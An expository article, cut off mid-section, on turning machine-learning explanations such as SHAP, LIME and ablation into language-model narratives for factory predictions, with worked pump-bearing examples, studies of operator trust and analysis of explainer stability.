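# Language-model explanations of machine-learning predictions in industry: consistency, fairness and bias

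## How does a model's prediction become a written explanation?

Factories use machine-learning models to predict when a cutting tool will wear out, when a bearing will fail, and which parts will leave the line with a defect. Such a model learns from past sensor readings and what followed them, and its output is usually a number or label, such as a 62% chance of failure or "severe wear". Most of these models are black boxes, meaning that people can't tell from a model's inner workings why it produced a given output. Research in explainable AI tries to supply the reasons afterward. Its best-known methods give each input a score for its effect on the prediction. Since about 2023, researchers have also been using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to turn those scores into a few sentences for engineers, operators and managers.

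The prose is easier to read than the scores, but writing it can introduce errors, because a language model can write a fluent paragraph that contradicts the numbers in its prompt. The prediction model produces the output that needs explaining, and the narrating model is the language model that writes the explanation, called the narrative.

### One alarm, from sensor to sentence

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining*, built the whole chain for a computer-controlled milling machine and ran it on public recordings of three tools wearing out. Three accelerometers measure vibration 50,000 times a second while the tool cuts. A program uses one second of data from each cutting pass to compute 84 summary figures, or features, such as the average strength of the vibration and its spread across frequencies,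 and keeps the ten most useful. The prediction model, a small neural network that reads sequences in order, takes those ten features over the last seven passes and assigns probabilities to incipient, normal and severe wear.

On the eighteenth pass of one tool, the network predicted "incipient" with a probability of only 0.55. Any prediction with a probability below 0.85 is flagged for human review. A method called an explainer then computes why the network gave that output. It assigns each feature an attribution, a signed number for that feature's effect on this one prediction. The feature with the largest effect counted against "incipient" (−3.71), the second-largest counted for it (+3.52), and three of the top five counted against it.

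A program then wrote all of this into an evidence record, a structured table with the predicted state, the probability, the five attributions, the recent trend of each feature, the review flag and an action code. The narrating model received that record and a set of instructions, but had no access to the raw signal or the network. Its report grouped the features by whether they supported the prediction, connected the conflict to trends that had recently reversed, and recommended measuring the wear before doing anything else. The tool's actual state was incipient.

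The important design choice is to record every fact before the narrating model starts writing. A program or a person can then check the narrative against the record, and anything the record doesn't contain must have come from the narrating model.

Records passed to the language model differ in layout. The prompt in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) contains a table with each feature's attribution, value, average and description. The system for energy data in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (2026) also passes structured fields to the language model and leaves out the chart images. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, point out that a language model needs feature values as well as attributions to write a coherent account. They also add the averages of a comparison group so that readers can see which values are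 unusual.

### A pump bearing

In an invented example, a prediction model estimates the probability that a water pump bearing will fail within seven days. Its average estimate over the training data, called the base value, is 0.10. Today its estimate for one bearing is 0.62, which is above the alarm threshold of 0.50.

| Feature | Value today | Plant average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 7.1 mm/s | 2.8 mm/s | +0.30 |
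| Bearing temperature | 84 °C | 66 °C | +0.15 |
| Load | 92% of rated | 75% of rated | +0.12 |
| Hours since lubrication | 2,900 | 1,400 | −0.05 |

The base value and the four attributions add up to the prediction: 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.62.

In the last row, the attribution is negative even though this bearing has gone twice the usual time without grease, which any maintenance engineer would expect to make things worse. This may not be a mistake. If the plant's technicians grease noisy bearings early and leave quiet ones alone, then a long interval in the training data indicates a bearing that nobody was worried about, and the prediction model has learned to lower its estimate accordingly. The attribution describes how the model uses the interval, which may have little to do with how greasing affects the bearing. The table doesn't include this explanation, so a narrating model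 that offered it would be guessing, even if the guess was right.

A faithful narrative of the record could read as follows.

> This bearing has an estimated 62% probability of failing within seven days, compared with an average of 10%. Vibration is the main reason. At 7.1 mm/s, it is well above the plant average of 2.8 mm/s and raises the estimate by 30 percentage points. The bearing temperature of 84 °C adds 15 points, and the load, at 92% of rated capacity, adds 12. The 2,900 hours since the last lubrication lower the estimate by 5 points, although the interval is longer than usual. The available data do not explain this last effect.

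If the last two sentences were replaced with "The overdue lubrication adds to the risk", the paragraph would be shorter, smoother and more convincing to an engineer, but it would contradict the explainer's output. A statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the record is a plausible falsehood.

### Where the attributions come from

The attributions in the table are of the kind that SHAP produces. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea from game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint payout among players. The features are the players and the prediction is the payout. For a model with $n$ features, the attribution of feature $i$ is

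$$\phi_i=\sum_{S:\,i\notin S}\frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is any group of features without $i$, $s$ is the number of features in $S$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the values of those features are known. The bracket is the change in the output when feature $i$ joins the group. The fraction weights that change by the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

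The averaging matters because a feature's contribution can depend on which other features are already known. In the pump example, suppose that vibration alone would raise the estimate from 0.10 to 0.36, temperature alone would raise it to 0.21, and the two together would raise it to 0.55. Vibration then adds 0.26 if it comes before temperature and 0.34 if it comes after. Each case occurs in half of all orderings, so vibration's average contribution is 0.30. Temperature adds 0.11 if it comes before vibration and 0.19 if it comes after, an average of 0.15. The contributions of load and lubrication in this example don't depend on what else is known.

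SHAP values have a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, better known as additivity: the base value plus all the attributions equals the prediction exactly,

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i \phi_i.$$

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations of this additive form, only Shapley values combine additivity with two further properties. The first is that a missing feature gets an attribution of zero. The second, which they call consistency, is that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall. This property compares two prediction models and does not concern whether repeated explanations agree. The theorem does not specify what it means for a feature to be "unknown". Lundberg and Lee use the model's expected output given the known features, and their general-purpose estimates then treat the features as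 independent, although load and temperature on a real pump are not. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that this choice has consequences. Two engineers who run SHAP on the same bearing but treat unknown features differently can get different tables.

A complex model may be impossible to summarise as a whole, so LIME instead imitates it only near one case (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). For the pump, LIME would generate thousands of slightly altered readings, run the prediction model on each, and fit a simple formula to the results, usually a linear one with few terms, giving more weight to readings closer to the real one. Formally, it chooses the simple model $g$ that minimises $\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the mismatch between $g$ and the prediction model $f$ near the case $x$, $\pi_x$ is the weighting by closeness,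 and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's explanations have the same additive form as SHAP's, but that its usual weights, which are rules of thumb, do not produce Shapley values, so the parts may fail to add up to the prediction.

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the inputs that would have led to a different output if everything else had stayed the same. It contains no attributions. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. Ideally the change is as small as possible, though Wachter and colleagues note that several different counterfactuals may help more than the smallest one, and that it matters whether the person can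 change the variable. For the pump, "with the load at 60%, the estimate would have been 0.47 and there would have been no alarm" is useful to an operator, who can reduce the load but can't set the vibration directly. This statement describes the model and doesn't establish whether a lower load would save the bearing.

Feature ablation is the simplest of these methods, and it is the one Chen and colleagues used. They replaced one feature at a time with its average from the training data, ran the network again, and recorded the difference:

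$$\Delta_j=l_{\hat y}(x)-l_{\hat y}(x^{\setminus j})$$

Here $l_{\hat y}$ is the network's raw score for the state it predicted, before conversion into a probability, and $x^{\setminus j}$ is the input without feature $j$. The method needs only one extra run per feature and gives the same answer every time. But the differences need not add up to the gap between the prediction and the base value, so they can't be read as shares of it. If an engineer ablated the pump's features one by one, with removal defined as in the SHAP example, vibration would score 0.34, temperature 0.19, load 0.12 and lubrication −0.05. These add up to 0.60, while the prediction is only 0.52 above the base value, because the joint effect of vibration and temperature counts twice. If a narrating model turned the milling score of −3.71 into a percentage, the result would be meaningless, because the milling scores are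 not in units of probability.

SHAP, LIME and ablation are closely related methods. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 methods into one framework, which defines each method by how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises each feature's influence. Because methods differ in these choices, the verb "contributed" in a narrative can refer to quite different quantities, and the record passed to the narrating model identifies which one is meant only if it names the explainer.

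### From charts and templates to language models

Explainers usually present their results as charts, which data scientists can read. A machine operator wants to know whether to change the tool, and a bar chart of attributions does not answer that. In MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*, the researcher Kalyan Veeramachaneni says that a chart of more than a hundred features is unwieldy, but that showing only the top ten leaves people wondering what happened to the others. Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explainability in Context* that an explanation that satisfies a developer may be a poor one for a user or a specialist in the field.

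The older way to turn a model's numbers into words is the rule template, a fixed sentence with blanks that a program fills in. A template cannot invent anything, but it is limited in what it can express. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (2022), which designed such templates for text classifiers, notes that putting every attribution into words would make the explanation too long to be useful. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, describe template text as controllable but rigid, and language-model text as fluent but harder to control. They illustrate the difference with a loan applicant whom a model rates as a good risk. The descriptive version lists five features and five numbers. The narrative version begins with the size of the loan, which counts against the applicant, then gives the applicant's age as the strongest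 factor in their favor, followed by the smaller effects. Both versions contain the same facts, but the narrative shows how they fit together.

Templates can be more sophisticated, however. Chen and colleagues wrote a basic template and another with a rule for each kind of evidence. The second template groups features by the sign of their effect, distinguishes lasting trends from reversing ones, mentions any disagreement between classifiers and adjusts the urgency of the wording to the action code. It has no rules for particular combinations of evidence, which multiply quickly. A language model has a real advantage in handling these combinations, and it can also write separate versions for the operator and the plant manager without anyone programming either.

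Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) set out the approach early, in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, and called the resulting explanations XAIstories. They gave GPT-4 a description of the dataset and its features, an explanation of SHAP, and a table of feature values and attributions, then asked for at most eight sentences about the features with the largest effects. Readers liked the stories, and much of the later work follows the same method.

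The prompt asked for a "plausible, fluent story", but a plausible story can be inaccurate. In one published example, about a rejected loan application, the table lists the applicant's housing as rented, while the story puts the applicant in "their own house". A reader who saw only the story would have no reason to suspect the error.

Cedro and Martens include cause and effect among the defining features of a narrative. This seems to me the deeper difficulty, because an evidence record contains signs and sizes but no causes.

 

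When a language model is told to explain a prediction as a connected story, it needs causes to link the events, and its general knowledge is the most readily available source. Chen and colleagues had good reason to forbid their model from introducing physical mechanisms. The two strongest features on the eighteenth pass were average vibration readings, which mostly reflect sensor offset and slow drift, so any explanation involving the cutting edge would have been invented.

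Fluency alone does little to make an explanation informative. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested how well explanations help a language-model judge predict another model's answers to new questions about a text. Template sentences that quoted the most influential passage raised the share of exact matches by 10 to 17 percentage points. When a language model rewrote the same evidence as one concise sentence, the gain shrank to about 2 points. The smoother text was clearly less informative, although some of the loss may come from the shortening, and reading comprehension is very different from predictions about bearings.

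### Narrating an explanation or inventing one

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about bearings, so an engineer could skip the explainer, give one the sensor readings and the alarm, and ask for the reason. Martens and colleagues call the results LLMstories, to distinguish them from stories based on an explainer's output. However, the language model has no access to how the prediction model works. Given 2,900 hours without grease and a high estimate, it would very likely attribute the alarm to the lack of grease. That may be sound advice about bearings in general, but it is a false account of why this alarm went off.

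Chen and colleagues gave the language model only the predicted wear state and its probability, with a one-sentence prompt. Of the 349 reports that their checking program could read, 228 contained claims about influential features or trends that nothing in the prompt supported. When given the full record and detailed instructions, the same language model made no unsupported claims of this kind in 550 readable reports.

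*In-Context Explainers* (2023) reports that language models can explain other models' predictions about as well as standard explainers do, but its framework relies on in-context learning, in which the prompt gives the language model samples of the task to work from. *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which language models did better with SHAP rankings than when they had to infer the importance of features themselves. In *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026), a language model picks reasons from a shopper's history without seeing any attributions, but the paper does not offer those reasons as a replacement for an explainer.

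Even if unaided explanations became as accurate as SHAP, a separate explainer would still have the advantage of leaving a record that people can check the text against.

### Faithfulness, consistency, fairness and bias

People often ask whether such narratives are "reliable", and the word covers several properties that can fail separately.

Faithfulness is agreement between the narrative and what the explainer computed. The pump narrative is faithful if it gives the correct signs, order of importance and values. Saying that overdue lubrication caused the bearing problem would be unfaithful even if this is true, because it doesn't match what the explainer computed.

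The explainer can be wrong about the prediction model. An explanation needs what Ribeiro and colleagues call local fidelity, which means it has to match how the model behaves near the case in question. If SHAP has distorted the table by treating load and temperature as independent, a narrative that matches the table will repeat the distortion. Bilal, Ebert and Lin (2025) observe in *LLMs for Explainable AI* that explanations of this kind can also change a good deal after a small change in the input. Checking the text against the table will not reveal either problem.

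Run-to-run consistency is the extent to which repeated narratives of the same record have the same content. It differs from accuracy, though the two are easy to confuse. A narrating model that wrongly gave lubrication as the cause in all of a hundred runs would be perfectly consistent.

Fairness concerns whether the narratives are equally faithful, equally complete and comparable in tone for different groups of people. In a factory, these may be groups of readers. If engineers are told about all four of the pump's features and operators only about vibration, the operators never learn that the load, which they control, is part of the problem, even though every sentence they read is true. The groups may also be workers whom a prediction concerns. Protected attributes then matter, which are personal characteristics such as sex, age or race on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Van den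 Bulck and colleagues use "disparity" for a statistically significant difference in narratives between social groups, or between versions of the prompt that disclose, withhold or swap such an attribute. They treat the step from attributions to prose as a separate source of unfairness, so a fair prediction model with a fair explainer can still lead to unfair text.

Bias here means a systematic shift in the narrative away from the evidence and toward associations the narrating model learned in training. It shows in the direction of the errors. If a narrating model sometimes turned lubrication's minus into a plus and about as often turned a plus into a minus, it would be inaccurate but not biased. If it made only the first error, the one that agrees with the maintenance manual, it would be biased. It could still be fair, since it would mislead the engineer and the operator alike. Bias and unfairness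 can occur together when the learned associations are about people. For example, a record on defective parts might include the age of the worker at the machine, and the narrating model might have picked up generalizations about older workers from its training text.

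## Why do people in factories distrust black-box predictions?

Operators have to decide how to respond to a prediction, usually without being able to tell whether it is wrong. Following a wrong prediction and ignoring a correct one both cost money, and somebody has to answer for the mistake. Much of the distrust that researchers have found in factories comes from this situation. Explaining the reasons behind a prediction helps in some settings, but operators and engineers also want evidence that past predictions were reliable, and they want to make the final decision themselves.

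### How much distrust is there?

Many writers take this distrust for granted. Tan and Hoffmann (2026), both researchers at the automation company ABB, write in *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* that plant operators and maintenance technicians will switch software off the first time it gives a false output they can't explain. Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at the chemical company Dow, goes further in Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*. He says an operator who can't explain what the system is doing "is obligated to turn it off", because the operator's job is to keep the plant safe. All three know the industry well, but they give no figures for how often operators turn systems off. The Chemical Processing article also describes Albemarle, a chemicals company that runs thousands of predictive models in its plants and credits AI and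 analytics with savings of more than $150 million a year.

The best measurement comes from a Siemens electronics factory, where Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*) asked the workers of one shift to inspect 200 product images each, 9,600 assessments in all. An AI system gave every product a score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). The researchers randomly assigned some workers to see only the score and others to also see a heatmap of where the defect seemed to be. Workers who saw only the score overruled 6.5% of the correct predictions, compared with 1.4% for workers with the heatmap. Workers in both groups would sometimes overrule a correct score because they misread the image, so the difference is due to the heatmap.

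The workers who saw only a score reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, which is the average of their accuracy on faultless and on defective products. The AI system alone reached 95.6%, so the workers would have done better on average by always following its predictions. Still, they accepted more than nine in ten of its correct predictions.

*Decision-Making with Machine Prediction* (Harris and Yellen, 2024) studied several hundred technicians at a large American truck fleet that bought a breakdown-prediction tool in March 2020. The usual weekly rate of engine repairs was 10.5%, and an alert raised the chance of a repair in the same week by 18 percentage points. Clearly, the technicians took the alerts into account but didn't follow them automatically.

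Interview studies are much smaller. For *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, Mević and Krivić interviewed four process engineers at the chipmaker Infineon for about 15 minutes each. All four called explainability essential, but AI played almost no part in their daily work, so they were describing what they would want before trusting a system rather than distrust they had developed by using one. For *Intelligent Process Control*, Koskinen, Heikkilä and colleagues (2025) studied an AI service already in use, which recommends chemical doses at the wastewater plant of a Finnish cardboard factory. After a few months, the plant's two operators did not fully trust it and treated it as one source of information among several.

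Decroix, Vereecke and Vanderheyden (2025) interviewed managers and operators at three manufacturers for *Trust in smart manufacturing technologies* and found that managers often felt confident while operators hesitated.

Distrust may not be the main thing keeping AI out of factories. The experts interviewed for *Bridging the Gap by Analyzing AI Deployment Challenges and Solutions in Manufacturing* (2025) pointed to poor infrastructure, difficulty in scaling up, missing skills and the lack of a plan for maintaining the models.

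### When is a 0.62 worth a stop?

The pump bearing with an estimated 62% chance of failing within seven days shows what an operator has to weigh. Suppose that stopping the pump to replace the bearing costs €12,000 in labor and lost production, whether or not the bearing would have failed, and that the replacement always prevents the failure. An unplanned failure costs €30,000. If $p$ is the true probability of failure, running on costs €30,000 × $p$ on average. Stopping therefore pays when

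$$30{,}000\,p>12{,}000,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{12{,}000}{30{,}000}=0.40.$$

At 0.62, running on costs €18,600 on average, so the operator saves €6,600 by stopping.

This assumes that 0.62 is the true probability. A prediction model is calibrated if about 62% of the bearings it rates at 62% fail. Suppose this model overestimates the risk for pumps of this type, and only 30% of such bearings fail. Running on then costs €9,000 on average, and stopping costs €3,000 more. The right decision is now to keep the pump running, although the screen still shows 0.62.

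SHAP attributions account for the 0.62 whether or not it is right, so they can't settle this question, but they can give the operator something to check. If vibration is the main reason for the alarm, a technician can examine the bearing. Suppose an examination costs €1,000 and shows for certain whether the bearing will fail. Examining first, and stopping the machine only if necessary, costs €8,440 on average if the true probability is 0.62 and €4,600 if it is 0.30. In both cases, this is cheaper than either stopping at once or continuing to run the machine. Real examinations are less conclusive, but the example helps to explain what the Infineon engineers asked for. One wanted the system "to tell me where to look for the error", others wanted confidence scores and some sign of whether the model had enough data, and none of the four asked for attribution scores.

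The break-even point also depends on circumstances that the model has no data on. If a stop today would spoil a batch and cost €20,000, the threshold rises to 0.67, and the pump should keep running. The truck technicians were in the same position, because their alerts covered the risk of a breakdown but not the cost of a repair. So an operator who ignores an alarm may fully believe the prediction and still have a good reason not to stop.

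### Why false alarms do so much damage

Suppose the plant sets its alarm at the break-even point of 0.40. The plant has 100 pumps, and 10 will fail this week. The model raises an alarm for 8 of those 10 and for 9 of the 90 healthy pumps. Of the 17 alarms, 9 are false, so an operator who responds to every one will find nothing wrong more than half the time.

The operator should still respond to every alarm, because the seventeen stops cost €204,000, while the eight failures they prevent would have cost €240,000. When failures are expensive enough, it can be worth acting on every alarm even if most are false, though it's unlikely to feel that way to the person walking out to the pumps. The correct alarms may not feel like successes either. If the operator stops the pump in time, a prevented failure looks just like a false alarm unless someone opens the bearing and finds the damage.

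An inspection system at the Silverline kitchen-appliance factory made this sort of error. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) reports that the system's defect detection was about 85% accurate and that most of the mistakes were false alarms on white cooker hoods. In interviews, operators were wary of delegating quality decisions to the system. But eye-tracking showed that they looked at the product 82% less often during inspection than before, so they were apparently relying on it a good deal. Behavioral studies are preferable where they exist, because people's stated trust can differ from how they act.

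### Who answers for the shutdown?

The threshold of 0.40 follows from the plant's costs, and operators have costs of their own. An unnecessary stop has somebody's name on it. Suppose that an operator cares about the plant's money and also dreads the blame for a needless stop as much as a €20,000 loss. Stopping now seems worthwhile only if

$$12{,}000+20{,}000\,(1-p)<30{,}000\,p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p>0.64.$$

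This operator would let the pump run at 0.62 even while fully believing the number. An operator in a plant that punishes breakdowns more than stops would stop the pump more readily. Rather than a better explanation of the prediction, both operators need to know what will happen to them if it is wrong. The Infineon engineers similarly said that nobody can hold an AI system accountable, so management should decide who is accountable.

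Following a machine's advice can also make a worker look bad. In an experiment outside manufacturing, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers relied less on AI recommendations when an evaluator could see this, and performed worse as a result. When workers rated one another, they penalized three additional uses of AI advice slightly more than one wrong answer. If factory supervisors judge operators the same way, operators have a reason to overrule the system that is unrelated to its accuracy.

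Lee, Su and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing*, note that engineers find it hard to trust models whose reasoning they can't see, particularly where the stakes are high. Certifiers and insurers, who have to vouch for such a model from outside the plant, may find it harder still. A certifier tests a system under stated conditions, so the certificate may no longer apply if engineers later retrain the model on new data. An insurer will struggle to price mistakes that nobody can anticipate. Without certification or insurance, the company would bear any loss alone, so a manager may refuse to let even an accurate model stop a machine.

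Tan and Hoffmann write that workers and works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees within a company, fear surveillance and replacement. Records that help predict tool wear can also show who was running the machine and how often that person ignored advice. Operators who correct the model's mistakes may wonder whether they will still be needed once the model improves. It is unclear how widespread these fears are. The Infineon engineers mentioned that AI might take over routine tasks but did not regard it as a threat in itself. Explaining the vibration reading would not reassure workers who do feel threatened, because they worry about what the employer will do with the system.

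*The Operator 4.0* (Naessens, 2025) reports case studies with operators, managers and the staff who introduce new technology, in which social factors and values shaped trust alongside the system's performance. *AI Trustworthiness in Manufacturing* makes the stronger claim that trust fails more often because of conflicting values and poor communication than because of technical faults, but it bases this on the wider literature on trust, not on a count of failures in factories.

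### Old controllers and process knowledge

Tan and Hoffmann point out that industrial customers are used to hardware and software that behave the same way for five or ten years. A conventional control loop might open a valve whenever a temperature falls below a set point, so anyone who has watched it for a month can predict what it will do.

Automation had begun to break this habit before machine learning arrived. Advanced process control adjusts many variables at once to keep a plant near its best operating point, and *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) notes that operators used to single loops may find its moves unintuitive and disable it. A trained neural network can be as deterministic as a control loop, always giving the same output for the same input, but operators can no longer predict that output themselves.

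Operators also know things that are missing from the model. In the Finnish wastewater plant, they could explain why the service was sometimes wrong. Added chemicals took time to show up in the measurements, dirt collected on the instruments, and the weather changed the temperature of the outdoor pools. The recommendations were also wrong during planned changes to the process, and software updates had sometimes left the service with incorrect network addresses. The operators had worked out much of this themselves. They kept using the readings they considered reliable and compared the rest with their own knowledge. They had judged the system about right, so it would be odd to call this a problem of trust.

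An accurate explanation of how a model works can lower people's trust in it when the model conflicts with what they know about the process. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, the EXPLAIN Project's guidebook, draws on eight industrial use cases and notes that measures of feature importance often rest on correlations, while operators think about causes. For example, an engineer who reads that 2,900 hours without grease lowered the pump's estimated risk may well conclude that the model is broken.

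Operators make sense of a strange reading by comparing it with past data. For *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues watched and interviewed ten control room operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants. Most of the operators knew nothing about how machine-learning models work. When a process drifted, they plotted related variables for up to the past eight hours. If that didn't reveal the cause, they searched back weeks, months or even a year for a similar situation and looked at what had worked then. The researchers built a prototype that searched the history in a similar way, and the five operators who tried it preferred a combination of these past cases and feature importance.

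### Does explanation cure distrust?

In the Siemens experiment it largely did, and the result was better than a simple increase in trust. Trust is warranted when people follow a system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, so measuring warranted trust requires knowing how often they do each. Senoner and colleagues reported both rates for the factory workers and for 113 radiologists who looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays with the same kind of help.

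| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers: wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists: correct predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists: wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

With the heatmap, factory workers followed more good advice and rejected more bad advice, without taking longer. The radiologists followed more good advice but also more bad advice. Their balanced accuracy still rose from 79.1% to 83.8% because most of the advice was good. These results don't show whether written explanations also lead people to follow more bad advice.

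The difference may be due to how easily people can check what the heatmap shows. A worker who sees a mark over an empty socket can look at the socket and confirm that the component is missing. A shadow on an X-ray is harder to interpret, so a heatmap can more easily sway the person reading it. Most industrial predictions are probably closer to the X-ray. An operator can't confirm that a bearing will fail by looking at its vibration reading, so the Siemens result is weak evidence about predictive maintenance, although it is strong evidence about visual inspection.

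Little of the evidence comes from predictive maintenance. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) had three press-line operators handle simulated faults with and without explanations, and found that their trust was steadier with explanations. But the version with explanations also recommended what to do, so even a much larger trial of this design could not have shown whether the explanations or the recommendations steadied their trust.

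The truck technicians, meanwhile, made good use of a tool whose alerts gave only the type of fault and its severity. Harris and Yellen estimated how well the technicians' beliefs about risk separated trucks that would break down from those that wouldn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.704 with the tool and 0.598 without it. They estimated savings of $240 to $480 per truck per year, or 85% of what better repair decisions could have achieved. The savings came from skipping unnecessary repairs, which took some trust in the tool because technicians had to leave an engine alone when no alert appeared. These figures are estimates from an economic model. In the raw data, the numbers of repairs and breakdowns barely changed, and repair costs rose. The data on decisions made with the tool also start a year after it arrived, when the technicians had already had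 plenty of time to learn how reliable its alerts were.

Interviewees also linked trust to experience with a system. One Infineon engineer would first run an AI system alongside the existing procedure and compare the results, and others wanted to see less scrap or several years of correct predictions. The Finnish operators said that their trust had grown, although Koskinen and colleagues can't tell whether this was due to improvements in the service or to time spent with it. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British air traffic controllers at work, describes how they keep refining their sense of when a tool is trustworthy and share it with colleagues, and considers this just as important as formal training. In *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*, operators lost trust in a model because its predictions often failed to match the actual condition of the batteries.

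Operators also want to keep control over decisions. Those at power plants who tried one of the EXPLAIN Project's dashboards insisted that AI should alert them but never act, and that the final judgment should be theirs. They rated feature importance as the dashboard's most helpful part because it could direct a colleague in the field to the source of a problem. The Infineon engineers, by contrast, showed no interest in attribution scores, but they were answering a general question about what they would need to know, while the operators were using a screen that pointed to a particular sensor.

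No experiment has compared better explanations with a longer track record or a firmer right to overrule the model, so nobody can say exactly how much each one matters. The better experiment supports explanations, but it used a task where workers could check the answer by looking. When they can't, of the three, only a record of past predictions directly shows how often a prediction with a score of 0.62 has been right.

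## How stable are the explanations that the language model is given?

Even a narrative that is perfectly faithful to its evidence record can mislead an engineer if that record is unstable or describes the prediction model badly. Variation from random sampling is the easiest problem to deal with, because more computing reduces it. Correlated sensors, which are common on most machines, are harder to deal with because they allow several defensible attributions for the same prediction.

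### Running the same explainer twice

SHAP's formula needs the prediction model's output for every combination of known and unknown features. The pump's four features give 16 combinations, but the milling system's original 84 would give about 2 × 10²⁵. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version for models of any kind, therefore tries a random sample of combinations and fills in the unknown features from a sample of past cases, called the background data. LIME generates its altered readings at random. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that each run therefore fits its formula to different data unless the programmer fixes the random seed, the number that determines the draws.

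Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, compared the two methods by training a model on census data and repeatedly explaining its income predictions for the same 120 people. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP. Patel then rounded people's ages into three, five or ten bands without retraining the model. Under all six banding schemes, KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed by more than it usually varied between runs, but LIME's did so under only two. Anyone who ran LIME once before the rounding and once after could easily mistake noise for an effect. The order of the features barely changed. Likewise, if a plant records temperature in steps of five degrees, the language model's narrative might include a different number but give the same main reason.

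Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose a way to tell how much of a ranking is reliable. They run an explainer 50 times on the same case and measure how separate the attributions of two features are, from 0 (identical spreads) to 1 (no overlap). An explanation is $k$-stable if the separation between any two of its top $k$ features is at least a chosen threshold. If the pump's explanation were 2-stable but not 3-stable, a narrative could safely rank vibration above temperature, but not temperature above load. On two of four public datasets, SHAP used enough samples to give practically the same attributions every time. On the other two, the attributions of less important features overlapped more. LIME's rankings generally became unreliable after fewer features than SHAP's.

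### Compared with which pumps?

The choice of background data matters even without random sampling, because attributions are relative to that data. Suppose an engineer uses only pumps running at 92% load as background data, and these pumps are otherwise typical. The load no longer sets this pump apart, so the load's attribution falls from 0.12 to zero, and the base value rises from 0.10 to 0.22. The other attributions stay the same, and the total is still 0.62. The operator could then read in one narrative that the load adds 12 points and in another that it adds nothing. Both would be right, but the operator can only make sense of them if each states which pumps were used for comparison.

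Analysts often just take a random sample of cases. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained the same predictions of the same model five times, each time with a fresh sample of 100 cases, a number common in SHAP's own tutorials. For a neural network trained on the records of 45,000 borrowers, the most important feature differed in 43% of the comparisons between two runs. On two datasets with fewer than 1,000 cases, the feature that usually ranked first did so in 96 to 97% of runs. Some of the variation may come from the sampling of combinations, which the researchers couldn't fully control.

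The attributions changed only slightly, and a standard measure of numerical distance did not indicate a problem. But when several features have nearly equal attributions, a slight change can reorder them. A bar chart would look much the same in both runs, whereas a narrative that begins with "The main reason is" would name a different feature. Hwang and colleagues found large changes in ranking even for confident predictions.

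### Two sensors that always agree

Suppose a prediction model computes a risk score $f(a,b)=10a$ from the readings $a$ and $b$ of two temperature sensors on the same bearing housing, so it ignores sensor $b$. The two sensors always show the same value, which averages 0 on the scale used here, so the base value is 0. Today both read 1, so the score is 10.

To compute SHAP values, an analyst has to decide what the output is when only $b$ is known. Interventional SHAP sets $b$ to 1 and draws $a$ from the background data as if the two were unrelated. The output then averages 0 because $a$ does. Conditional SHAP uses only cases in which $b$ was 1, and $a$ was also 1 in all of them, so the output is 10.

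| Known sensors | Interventional output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only $a$ | 10 | 10 |
| Only $b$ | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

Each attribution is again an average over the possible orders, of which there are two here. Interventional SHAP gives

$$\phi_a=\tfrac12(10-0)+\tfrac12(10-0)=10,\qquad \phi_b=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(10-10)=0,$$

and conditional SHAP gives

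$$\phi_a=\tfrac12(10-0)+\tfrac12(10-10)=5,\qquad \phi_b=\tfrac12(10-0)+\tfrac12(10-10)=5.$$

A narrating model that received the first record could write this.

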